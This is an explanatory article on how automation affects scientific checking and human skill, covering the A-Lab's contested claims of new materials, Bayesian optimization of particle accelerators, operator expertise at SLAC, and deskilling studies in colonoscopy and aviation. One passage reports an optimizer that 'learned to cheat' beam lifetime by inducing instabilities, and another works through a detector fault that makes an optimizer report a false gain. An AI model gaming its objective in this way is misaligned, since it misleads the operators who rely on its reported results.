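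In the predicted version of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions. This ordering would cause a peak from layers about 4.20 ångströms apart, which Bragg's law puts at 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak. It looks like a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in a single crystal, a material that chemists have studied for years. The size of the unit cell supports this reading. The edge of the cell is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixed crystal it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's sample had an edge of 4.203, so the share of nickel is about

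x = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

which is close to the 25% in the formula. The robots had evidently made a compound with the intended composition, but without the order that would have made it new.

Other cases were similar. Five of the claimed compounds contained lead, antimony and a third metal, and other chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products gave identical patterns because they were variants of the same compound.

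Sometimes even an expert could not have told from the data whether a compound was ordered. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering would change only the heights of existing peaks, and only slightly. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, it would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. For such compounds, Leeman and colleagues argue that the known disordered version is the better explanation until someone finds evidence for the new ordered one.

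The critics accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three compounds as predicted, though they found only one of the three diffraction patterns convincing. This would be a success rate of 3 in 58, or 5%. Other researchers had already reported all three compounds, although the description of one, the natural mineral crocobelonite, appeared only after the A-Lab group had submitted its paper. Recognising that a compound is already known requires searching the literature, however skilled a researcher is at reading diffraction patterns.

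### What the 2026 correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data. He had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The group later re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. They judged the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. The removed compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, had been in the training data by mistake, so it could not count as new even to the software.

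| | Compounds made | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| After removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| After setting aside the four inconclusive compounds | 36 | 57 | 63% |

The A-Lab may still have made the four compounds listed as inconclusive in the correction. If further measurements confirmed all four, the success rate would return to 70%. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined as "full successes". Their set includes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds made with manual help.

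The group also withdrew the suggestion that the compounds were new to science. They wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform", and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The corrected supplement counts 42 compounds as made, including the two that needed manual help and the four inconclusive ones, and lists earlier reports of related materials for 38 of the 42. Many of these reports describe disordered versions or slightly different compositions.

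Leeman and colleagues had already answered this defence in 2024. They wrote that even if the compounds were new to the A-Lab, calling them "novel materials" was highly misleading. They also rejected the claim that the A-Lab had at least proved that the predicted compounds could be made. A search found no published response from them to the 2026 correction.

The two sides still disagree partly because they define success differently. The A-Lab group counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same basic structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues do not, because ordered and disordered versions can differ in magnetism, conductivity and other properties. Both sides could therefore agree on what the Mg₃NiO₄ synthesis produced and still disagree about whether it succeeded. A new definition cannot settle the cases with very poor fits, where they disagree about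 whether the target was there at all.

### How other predicted compounds have fared

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. They took the compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases. Only eight formed a predicted structure or another ordered one with the same composition, and other researchers had already reported three of those. Ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted structure. The rest separated into several substances, formed another kind of mixed crystal or gave patterns that the team could not identify.

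Three of the 34 (9%) met the strictest standard, which required an ordered structure and a composition that nobody had reported before. Counting every ordered product and every disordered relative as well would raise the total to 18 (53%). These rates are not directly comparable with the A-Lab's, because most of the compounds contained only metals and similar elements, whereas the A-Lab made oxides and phosphates. But they show how much a headline success rate can depend on how researchers count disordered products.

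Chemists can now estimate the risk of disorder before they start. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that predicts from a compound's formula alone whether elements will share positions. It gave 14 of their targets a probability of disorder above 50%, and none of those formed as predicted. Predictions can also work well in a family of compounds that chemists understand. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed with the expected order, and none had appeared in the experimental literature.

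### Why the errors got through

Automation could have let these errors through for any of four reasons: missing data, too little time, too much trust, or too little skill. The A-Lab case provides evidence on all four, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

Missing data explains some of the cases. X-rays barely distinguish neighbouring elements, the scans left out the lowest angles, and the four inconclusive compounds need another kind of measurement. Di Gianluca and colleagues had the same problem with two compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt. The peaks that would show whether iron and cobalt were ordered have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest peak, so more experience would not have helped anyone see them.

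Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. During the run, one person working eight hours every day would have had about 23 minutes for each of the 355 samples, which is not much for a difficult refinement. But the group had to check only the 41 claimed successes before publishing, and the journal accepted the paper almost five months after receiving it. Palgrave found serious problems from the published figures soon after publication.

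Too much trust in the software could explain why poor fits were published. If Leeman and colleagues are right, half of the full successes had fits that were obviously wrong. Noticing that a large peak is missing from the model takes much less skill than judging subtle disorder, so someone either did not look closely or did not consider the mismatch important.

The A-Lab team noticed some of the anomalies. When a fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one and refined it again. Their diagnosis was sensible and, for Mg₃NiO₄, probably right. The better fit should then have prompted them to ask whether the disordered compound was already known, but they recorded a success instead. Like the molecular biologists Dunbar observed, they saw the unexpected result and explained it, but in this case the explanation undermined the claim they were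 making.

The procedure also gave failures more scrutiny than successes. When the software judged that a synthesis had failed, it tried another recipe. When it judged that one had succeeded, the search ended, so nothing later in the run was likely to expose a false success. The paper also gave the failures more attention, examining the 17 failed targets one group at a time. For one of them, the researchers measured the proportions of the elements and found only 0.37 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, instead of the expected 0.66. They concluded that some of the phosphorus had evaporated. Leeman and colleagues wanted this kind of measurement for the claimed successes, and the A-Lab group evidently had the equipment and skill to make it.

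Incentives may have encouraged this imbalance, because each success raised the figure in the paper's abstract, while the critics had reason to look for mistakes. Milad Abolhasani, who runs a robotic chemistry group at North Carolina State University, said in Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* that hype had somewhat taken over and that researchers needed to go step by step. But he was commenting on the field, and there is no direct evidence of the A-Lab group's motives. People can also test a prediction too leniently because they sincerely expect it to be right.

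The evidence that the A-Lab's staff lost skill is weak. Palgrave was describing the AI's refinement when he called it "completely novice human level". Nobody tested how well the staff could read powder patterns before they automated the work, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline. The group also re-analysed the patterns by hand when challenged. Some members may never have learned to spot compositional disorder, but the paper does not identify who did the manual analysis or describe their training.

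Researchers without a self-driving laboratory have made a similar mistake. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted their samples themselves and identified the products by hand, yet they didn't learn that three of their compounds were already known until they searched the literature more thoroughly. One of the three had been in the ICSD all along, although the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". They caught the problem before publishing, but they had also read the criticism of the A-Lab. Both groups made the mistake because they had relied on the same database label to choose targets.

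The A-Lab's critics knew which impurities to expect, which elements tend to share positions in a crystal, and which old papers to look for. If laboratories stopped training people with this knowledge, errors like these could last much longer.

### Checking results at the A-Lab's present speed

The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American. If a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras from bed. The group carefully recorded these interruptions over 18 months and 2,455 samples. The average rate was about 3.9%, and it generally fell as the group learned what could go wrong. But a wrong identification does not stop a robot or trigger an alert, so this rate does not include such errors, and their frequency remains unknown from these figures.

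If a careful refinement took an hour, even the A-Lab's original speed of 21 samples a day would require almost three experts working full time. A laboratory can reduce this load by checking only the results it intends to publish or use. However, the software also uses unpublished results to choose the next recipe, so an early mistake could still misdirect later experiments.

A newer program called Dara makes some of the checking easier. It ranks several possible explanations of a powder pattern, and human experts then confirm the refinement or redo it. This addresses a weakness of the original A-Lab analysis, in which a good enough fit to the target could end the search for alternatives. An expert who sees a known compound listed beside a new one has a reason to compare them. The list helps only if it contains the right answer, so it must include disordered structures as well as ordered ones.

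Di Gianluca and colleagues first identified the products by hand, then repeated the work with an automatic search. They added a version of every ordered structure in the search in which the elements shared positions at random. The program ranked combinations of compounds by how well they matched the pattern, how stable they should be, and whether their amounts agreed with the ingredients. The AI model Claude ran refinements as the researchers instructed, but they made the final choices themselves.

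If experts identify the products by hand before seeing the software's answer, it cannot influence theirs. They also get regular practice, and the laboratory can count how often they and the software disagree. If experts instead choose from the software's ranked list, the laboratory can count how often they reject its first choice. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the experts have begun to accept whatever it ranks first. The laboratory would need samples of known composition to tell which.

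## Instruments tuned by Bayesian optimization: what operators still notice

Particle accelerators provide a different test from the A-Lab, because operators sit in the control room while software adjusts the machine. In many accelerators, magnets steer and focus a beam of electrons to produce X-rays, which scientists use to study proteins, batteries and other materials. Small changes to dozens of magnets can make the X-rays much brighter or lose the beam. Operators traditionally made these changes by hand, but several facilities now leave many of them to Bayesian optimization.

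### How the optimizer chooses a setting

The statistical model behind Bayesian optimization is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Kuklev, Emery and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enhanced Commissioning of the APS-U Accelerator Complex*, give a common formula for how strongly the model links two settings, x and x′:

k(x, x′) = s² exp[−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²]

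Here s is how much the output typically varies, and ℓ is roughly how far a setting must move before the output changes much.

The model gives each untried setting a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ, both of which depend mostly on results from nearby settings. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 everywhere, s and ℓ both equal 1, and the first measurement gives exactly 1.0. The prediction half a unit away then becomes 0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.47. Two units away, the prediction is only 0.14 and the uncertainty is 0.99, almost as large as before the measurement.

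The program then scores the settings and tries the one with the highest score:

score = μ + κσ

The number κ (kappa) sets how much weight the program gives to uncertainty. With κ = 2, a setting with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1 scores 1.2, while one with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3 scores 1.4. The program therefore tries the second setting, even though its predicted result is worse. It would choose the first only if κ were below 1.

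This rule makes it hard for an operator to recognise a bad choice. A strange setting may be sensible exploration, so strangeness alone is weak evidence that something is wrong.

Someone also has to choose κ, which sets how much the search explores. Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez (2025), in *AI-Assisted Transport of Radioactive Ion Beams*, used Bayesian optimization at Argonne National Laboratory to guide radioactive ions from their source to an experiment. With κ = 2, they found no beam after about 100 tries. They restarted from the same settings with κ = 3 and found it in fewer than 20, then went back to κ = 2 to strengthen it. When a search finds nothing, it may be exploring too little or the equipment may be broken, and the operator has to judge which is more likely.

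### A detector that reads too high

An optimizer searches for high readings, so it can select settings where the detector reads too high. Suppose a steering magnet's best setting, A, gives a brightness of 1.0. At another setting, B, the beam grazes the pipe wall and the true brightness falls to 0.7, but radiation scattered from the wall adds 0.5 to the detector's reading, bringing it to 1.2.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
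|---|---|---|
| True brightness | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Main detector | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second detector, shielded from the wall | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Radiation monitor beside the pipe | Low | High |

Before trying B, the model might predict 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.3, which gives a score of 1.3 when κ is 2. If A has already been measured several times, its score will be close to 1.0, so the program tries B. The reading of 1.2 raises the predictions for neighbouring settings, which the program tries next. If the scattered radiation affects those readings too, they will seem to confirm the first one. The program then reports a 20% improvement, although the beam has become 30% dimmer.

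A check for surprising results would probably miss this. With measurement noise of 0.05, the reading at B is only (1.2 − 0.7) / √(0.3² + 0.05²) = 1.6 standard deviations from the prediction. Measuring B again would not help, because the detector would make the same error.

Other instruments would reveal the fault. The two detectors agree at A, but at B the main detector's reading is 1.7 times the shielded detector's reading. The radiation monitor shows that the beam is hitting something, and a scientist measuring a familiar sample would get a weaker signal than usual. Switching off the beam, a common test for false readings, would not expose this fault, because the scattered radiation would disappear too. An operator has to know which of these readings to compare, or someone has to program the comparison in advance.

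Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez faced a similar problem. Their detectors measured the beam by counting electrons from the decay of the radioactive ions it delivered. Ions that had arrived earlier were still decaying, which inflated the count. Without a correction, a setting could look better only because the program tried it later. They calculated this background and subtracted it, and removed the beam at the end of the run to measure the background that remained.

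### When the same setting gives different results

Basic Bayesian optimization assumes that a setting will give the same result tomorrow as today, apart from random noise. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons accelerators break this assumption.

Hysteresis makes a magnet's field depend on its past currents as well as its present one. The iron keeps some of its earlier magnetization, so a current of 50 amperes can produce a different field when raised from 20 than when lowered from 80. An optimizer that jumps back to its best setting may therefore fail to reproduce its best result. At Argonne, Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez left a magnet with this problem at a fixed setting. Kuklev and colleagues limited the size of each step when they tuned another accelerator there. An operator can check for hysteresis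 by approaching the same setting from both directions.

Accelerators also drift as temperature, humidity and ageing parts change the beam. Suppose brightness rises from 1.0 to 1.2 during a run. If retesting the original settings at the end gives 1.15, only 0.05 of the 0.2 increase came from the new settings. Without that retest, operators would credit the optimizer with the whole increase. Some versions of Bayesian optimization allow for drift, but Roussel and colleagues warn that facilities do not measure all its causes.

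Random noise can create a false improvement even on a stable machine. Suppose 100 settings all have a true brightness of 1.0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 100 readings will be about 1.13 on average, so anyone who reports it as the new optimum will claim a 13% gain that does not exist. A Gaussian process reduces this error by combining neighbouring readings, and measuring the highest-scoring setting again usually reveals it. Brief events, such as a spike in the power that accelerates the beam, can also make an ordinary setting look very good or very bad.

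These checks are simple, but they take beam time, and an optimizer runs them only if someone has programmed it to. *ML Optimization Methods for APS-U Commissioning* (Kuklev, Emery and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern tools almost always succeed if there is one smoothly varying goal, no more than about 40 settings, and no drift or hysteresis. Operators who know these conditions can at least recognise when a machine does not meet them.

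### Goals that leave something out

An optimizer can also follow its programmed objective exactly and still make the machine worse. In 2024, the team at the Advanced Photon Source, a ring-shaped X-ray source at Argonne, wanted to increase the beam's lifetime, a measure of how slowly the ring loses its stored electrons. Kuklev and colleagues reported in 2025 that the optimizer "quickly learned to cheat lifetime by inducing instabilities".

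The lifetime probably increased because the unstable beam spread out, so its electrons collided less often and knocked fewer of one another out of the beam. But scientists who use the X-rays want a small, steady beam. Someone looking only at the lifetime would have thought the tuning had succeeded, but could have seen the problem by also watching the beam's size and motion.

The team solved it with a live simulation of the magnets. For each proposed setting, the simulation calculated the chromaticity, which describes how the focusing changes with an electron's energy. Negative values could make the beam unstable, so the team penalized them heavily in the optimization. A later version skipped the measurement if the simulation predicted a forbidden value. With these limits, the team increased the beam lifetime by about 15% and the share of electrons injected into the ring by 12%.

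Adding a penalty works for a problem that somebody has already recognised. Operators often care about things that are harder to put in a formula, such as protecting equipment or keeping the machine easy to recover after a failure.

### How automatic tuning compares with tuning by hand

Automatic tuning often matches or beats people on the quantity it optimizes. Xu, Boltz and colleagues (2022) used it to adjust up to nine settings at an accelerator in Karlsruhe and got better results than with manual tuning (*Bayesian Optimization of the Beam Injection Process into a Storage Ring*).

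*Combining system models and ML-based control to enable new capabilities* (Edelen, 2025) describes larger differences. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, a version of Bayesian optimization that searches near known good settings improved beam lifetime 50 times faster than a human operator. The lifetime reached 41 hours, the longest yet seen there. At SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, a related method aligned a beam in five minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes by hand.

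Automatic tuning is not always faster or better than manual tuning. At Argonne's radioactive-beam facility, both took about 15 minutes for each section of the machine and delivered about 50% of the beam. Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez see the advantage of automatic tuning as freeing experts from constant adjustments. But experts practice their skills by making those adjustments, so they lose that practice when tuning is automated.

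People who develop or use these tools reported the comparisons. All the comparisons measured the beam, but none measured whether operators noticed more or fewer faults while the software was tuning.

By 2026, some operators used automatic tuning every day while others still did most of the work themselves. The Grenoble facility uses it in regular operation. *Online Deployment and Operational Experience of ML-Based Beam Tuning* (Ravichandran and Mustapha, 2026) reports that operators at ATLAS, a heavy-ion accelerator at Argonne, had been using a Bayesian tool for about a year by July 2026. The developers made a simpler version for rapid use, and operators asked for a way to tune several sections in sequence. The tool still has difficulties at high beam currents, where mistakes are riskier. The programme for SLAC's conference session *Operation of scientific systems* (2026) describes an ATLAS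 interface where the user selects a section and a task, then presses "execute".

According to the same programme, delivering a stable beam at SLAC's X-ray laser still depends on skilled operators' time. *Application of Machine Learning to Collision Parameter Tuning in the SuperKEKB Accelerator* (Takizawa, 2026) reports that people at SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan, still adjusted the colliding beams by hand in September 2026, although researchers had tried Bayesian optimization during the 2025–2026 run. Facilities may also switch to other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns a tuning strategy from repeated trials. *Automation Status and Plans* (Mayet, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning has outperformed Bayesian optimization and matched expert operators' results in much less time.

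Automatic tuning is also spreading to beamlines, the mirrors and lenses that carry X-rays from an accelerator to an experiment. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley describes using Bayesian optimization for alignment that people traditionally did by hand, and *Photon systems automation activities at EuXFEL* (2025) describes similar work near Hamburg. One attraction, according to *Automation with Bayesian optimization in the Karabo SCADA system*, is that less experienced users can operate the instruments. These users may get good data without ever learning how a badly aligned mirror affects it.

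### Faults that came to light at the Advanced Photon Source

The restart of the Advanced Photon Source in April 2024 shows that people can find a fault from an optimizer's behaviour. The facility had replaced its 25-year-old storage ring. The team planned to start the new one with standard physics methods but also prepared optimizers.

The first problem was that electrons were lost partway along the line that carries them to the ring. A program that adjusted only the steering magnets could not get them any further. The team then ran an optimization routine that also adjusted the focusing magnets. This got the beam nearly to the end of the line, but many electrons were still lost.

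Sajaev, Borland and colleagues (2025) report in *APS Upgrade* that the team then studied the changes the routine had made and saw that they would make sense if all five focusing magnets in the old part of the line were connected backwards. They tested this by measuring how the beam moved when they changed its steering. The result supported the idea, and an inspection of the tunnel confirmed it.

Engineers had designed the original machine for positrons, which have the opposite charge to electrons, and operators switched between the two by reversing the magnets' power supplies. The error arose during the upgrade, when workers disconnected the five magnets and reconnected them the wrong way round. The team had systematically checked the polarity of the new ring's magnets but not of these older ones. Sajaev (2025), in *APS-U Commissioning and Lessons Learned*, credits the extensive checks before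 start-up with helping the project succeed. A routine polarity check of the older magnets would have caught this fault before anyone needed the expertise to diagnose it.

The second problem was inside the ring, where the electrons completed their first turn but the team could not keep them circulating. They were clearly being lost near the septum, the magnet that guides new electrons into the ring. The team used a Bayesian optimizer to vary many settings at once, giving high priority to exploration. This produced the first measurable stored beam, about 40 microamperes with a lifetime of four seconds.

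That beam was unstable, and its settings were poorly suited to running the machine. But the optimizer had shifted the electrons' path by 2 millimetres at the septum, which suggested that something was in the way. The team kept this shift and returned everything else to its earlier values. After a few rounds of ordinary automatic correction, the ring held a beam of 50 microamperes with a lifetime of ten minutes.

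The team found the obstruction in June, while reinstalling the septum after a repair. The tube that carried the stored beam had bowed, so its wall touched the electrons' planned path instead of leaving a 3-millimetre gap. Before that, they had also used Bayesian optimization to map the available space, which needed about 150 measurements, while a regular grid took 1,024.

In both cases, software found a way around a fault and people asked why it worked. If the optimizer had produced a good beam despite the reversed magnets, the team might have had less reason to look for the error. Kuklev and colleagues note that a poor beam is often caused by broken equipment, which an optimizer cannot repair. But the optimizer may partly compensate for the fault, producing a satisfactory reading that hides the failing part. Laboratories could catch some of these faults by recording how far the optimizer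 has moved each setting from its usual value.

These cases support the claim that expertise matters, but they do not show that people must gain it by tuning manually. The specialists who made the diagnoses were working on a new machine, where surprises were common and everyone was looking for faults. An operator who starts automatic tuning on a normal night shift has less reason to examine the settings. Sajaev writes that the facility's schedule, which gives 5,000 hours a year to outside scientists, leaves too little time to study the new machine. Automatic tuning could free some time for that study, or the facility could give the extra hours to its users.

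### How experienced operators differ from novices

The most detailed evidence about operators' skill comes from SLAC's X-ray laser, the Linac Coherent Light Source, which includes a two-kilometre accelerator. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues, 2024) analyses the logs that its operators kept from 2009 to 2022.

Software searched about 350,000 entries and selected 2,088, written by 67 operators, about making the X-rays brighter. The operators commonly adjust 27 settings for this task. The researchers linked two settings when the same entry mentioned both, and gave more weight to pairs that often appeared together. They compared novices (up to a year of experience), intermediates (one to four years) and experts (more than four years).

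Operators at every level divided the settings into nearly the same three groups: those that steer the beam, those that control its energy and compression, and the rest. But experts made more connections between the groups. The table shows the average strength of links between groups as a fraction of the average strength of links within groups.

| Experience | Strength of links between groups |
|---|---|
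| Novice | 0.27 |
| Intermediate | 0.31 |
| Expert | 0.43 |

Novices most strongly linked two neighbouring settings in the undulator, the row of magnets where the electrons produce X-rays. Experts most strongly linked one of those settings to the compression of the electrons more than a mile away. This connection makes physical sense, because changing the compression also changes how the beam enters the undulator.

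Such knowledge could help an operator trace an anomaly. One who thinks only about the undulator may keep adjusting it when the cause is a mile upstream. But the researchers did not test this, or measure whether the experts produced brighter beams or caught more faults.

The logs are also an imperfect record of what operators know. Experts supervise novices and may influence what they write, and experienced people may stop recording steps that have become routine. Many of the 67 operators appear in more than one group because they gained experience during the 14 years. Only 26 wrote entries as experts, and they may have been best suited to the job from the start. Rahman and colleagues add that greater brightness is not always the operators' goal, because they must also consider safety, equipment limits and failures.

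A follow-up, *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025), found that the settings became more closely connected as operators gained experience. The difference appeared larger between novices and intermediates than between intermediates and experts, which suggests that people learn most in their early years. If so, new operators could lose more from automation than veterans would. The follow-up used the same logs as the first study, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

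The SLAC researchers also watched operators at work. *Humans in the loop* (Sundermier, 2025) describes how they recorded the screens, the machine's data and the operators' actions during tuning sessions, then asked the operators to explain their decisions. This method can capture details that a log leaves out, such as which displays operators look at and whom they consult. The team found that operators still handle many rare or unexpected situations, where AI systems have little data to learn from.

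Much of this knowledge is tacit. Jane Shtalenkova, a SLAC operations specialist who worked on the research, recalled wondering after two years in the job, "How does my brain even know how to do this?" SLAC's training had relied heavily on hands-on experience and informal advice. Shtalenkova is now using the findings to give trainees clearer guidance on complex tasks. This may reduce the practice new operators need to learn the connections experts make, but SLAC has not yet reported results.

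### Whether automatic tuning changes what operators learn

In Chui (2024), *A day in the life of a human-in-the-loop engineer*, Daniel Ratner, who heads SLAC's machine learning initiative, says that operators of a highly automated system have "less visibility into what's going on under the hood", which makes the system harder to recover when something goes wrong. He also says that too much automation can deprive operators of the experience they need to act decisively in a crisis.

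As with the biofoundry users, a better display might restore missing information, but operators who lack practice may need to return to manual control occasionally. Ratner develops these tools, so the warning is informed, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

Operators can also learn things from an optimizer that they would not learn from tuning by hand. After one run at Argonne, Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez calculated the correlation between each voltage and the beam's strength. It was −0.71 for one steering voltage and close to zero for two others. These correlations could help a trainee decide where to look first when the beam weakens. They could also mislead, because the optimizer had concentrated on promising settings, and a voltage that seemed unimportant there might matter elsewhere.

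Neither SLAC study compared operators who trained before automatic tuning with those who trained after it, so neither could detect a failure to acquire the skill. The existing logs might allow a first attempt, because SLAC researchers had published results from Bayesian tuning of the laser by 2020, well before the logs end. Researchers could compare operators with the same length of experience who started in different years. They would need to know how often each operator used the optimizer, and to account for other changes to the machine and to operator training. The log entries would still show only how operators describe their work, not how well they spot faults.

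A controlled experiment would be expensive. Segal, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Multi-Scale Cognitive Interaction Model of Instrument Operations* that ordinary experiments on human performance are feasible at the laser only in very simple cases, because beam time is scarce and costly, so they built a computer simulation of a team running an experiment. They also note that much of the operators' skill lies in handling unanticipated problems, which are difficult to study by watching normal shifts. Electron microscopes and quantum devices also need frequent tuning, and cheaper time on such equipment might make a controlled comparison easier.

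For now, facilities that automate still have people who learned to tune by hand. Trainees at SLAC spend about a year gaining basic knowledge and practical skills before working with minimal supervision. New operators at Fermilab, near Chicago, also work under supervision, according to *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026). Cotte (2024) reports that operators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have asked for a gradual transition, with time to adapt and a proper transfer of knowledge. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators would apply once the supervisors, too, had learned mainly by pressing "execute".

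## Measured skill loss in medicine, aviation and programming

Researchers have tested what doctors, pilots and programmers can do without the software they normally use. These tests are only indirect evidence about laboratories, but they measured people's performance rather than asking about it. Neither the accelerator teams nor the A-Lab's critics ran such tests on staff.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

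In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas in the video with a box as the doctor works. Hospitals often judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

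| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last column of the table complicates the story. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it. But the patients may also have changed, because

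detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

Suppose that before doctors started using AI, 40% of patients had an adenoma and the doctors found one in 71% of those patients. A later detection rate of 22.4% could mean that the doctors found an adenoma in only 56% of the patients who had one, or that they were as good as before but only 31.5% of the new patients had one.

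The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. They also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so hurried examinations are another possible cause.

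*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published criticisms. According to these, a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the fact that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. But the average did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate and weakens the first objection. The figure for advanced adenomas is more reassuring because it stayed at about 0.06, though these are usually larger, so a doctor who had become less watchful might still see them.

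Doctors may also have shifted their attention rather than lost a skill. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who expect AI to spot growths may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that the study understates the problem because it left out a flatter kind of growth that is harder to see. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on, as if waiting for the AI to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

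### Whether the effect lasts after AI is removed

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

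| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise). The trial therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but could have missed a smaller one.

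The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the last period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive without forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. The problem might still be permanent in a laboratory that never switches its software off.

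The trial provides weaker evidence on whether newcomers fail to acquire the skill. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last periods, which might have hidden any harm from AI, and no similar group trained without AI for comparison. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. The doctors who had been best at finding adenomas even improved faster after AI arrived. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary practice could also explain the improvement. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

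### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

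The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director is a display that shows pilots which control movements to make.) Flying towards the airport without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 10% of assigned altitudes, compared with 2% when using the autopilot, but the differences during this phase of flight were not statistically significant.

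The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the radio beacons. Their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended too low, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work".

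Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | Wrong airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

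Almost every pilot noticed every fault, but many did not follow up, even though working altimeters and heading indicators were available elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude.

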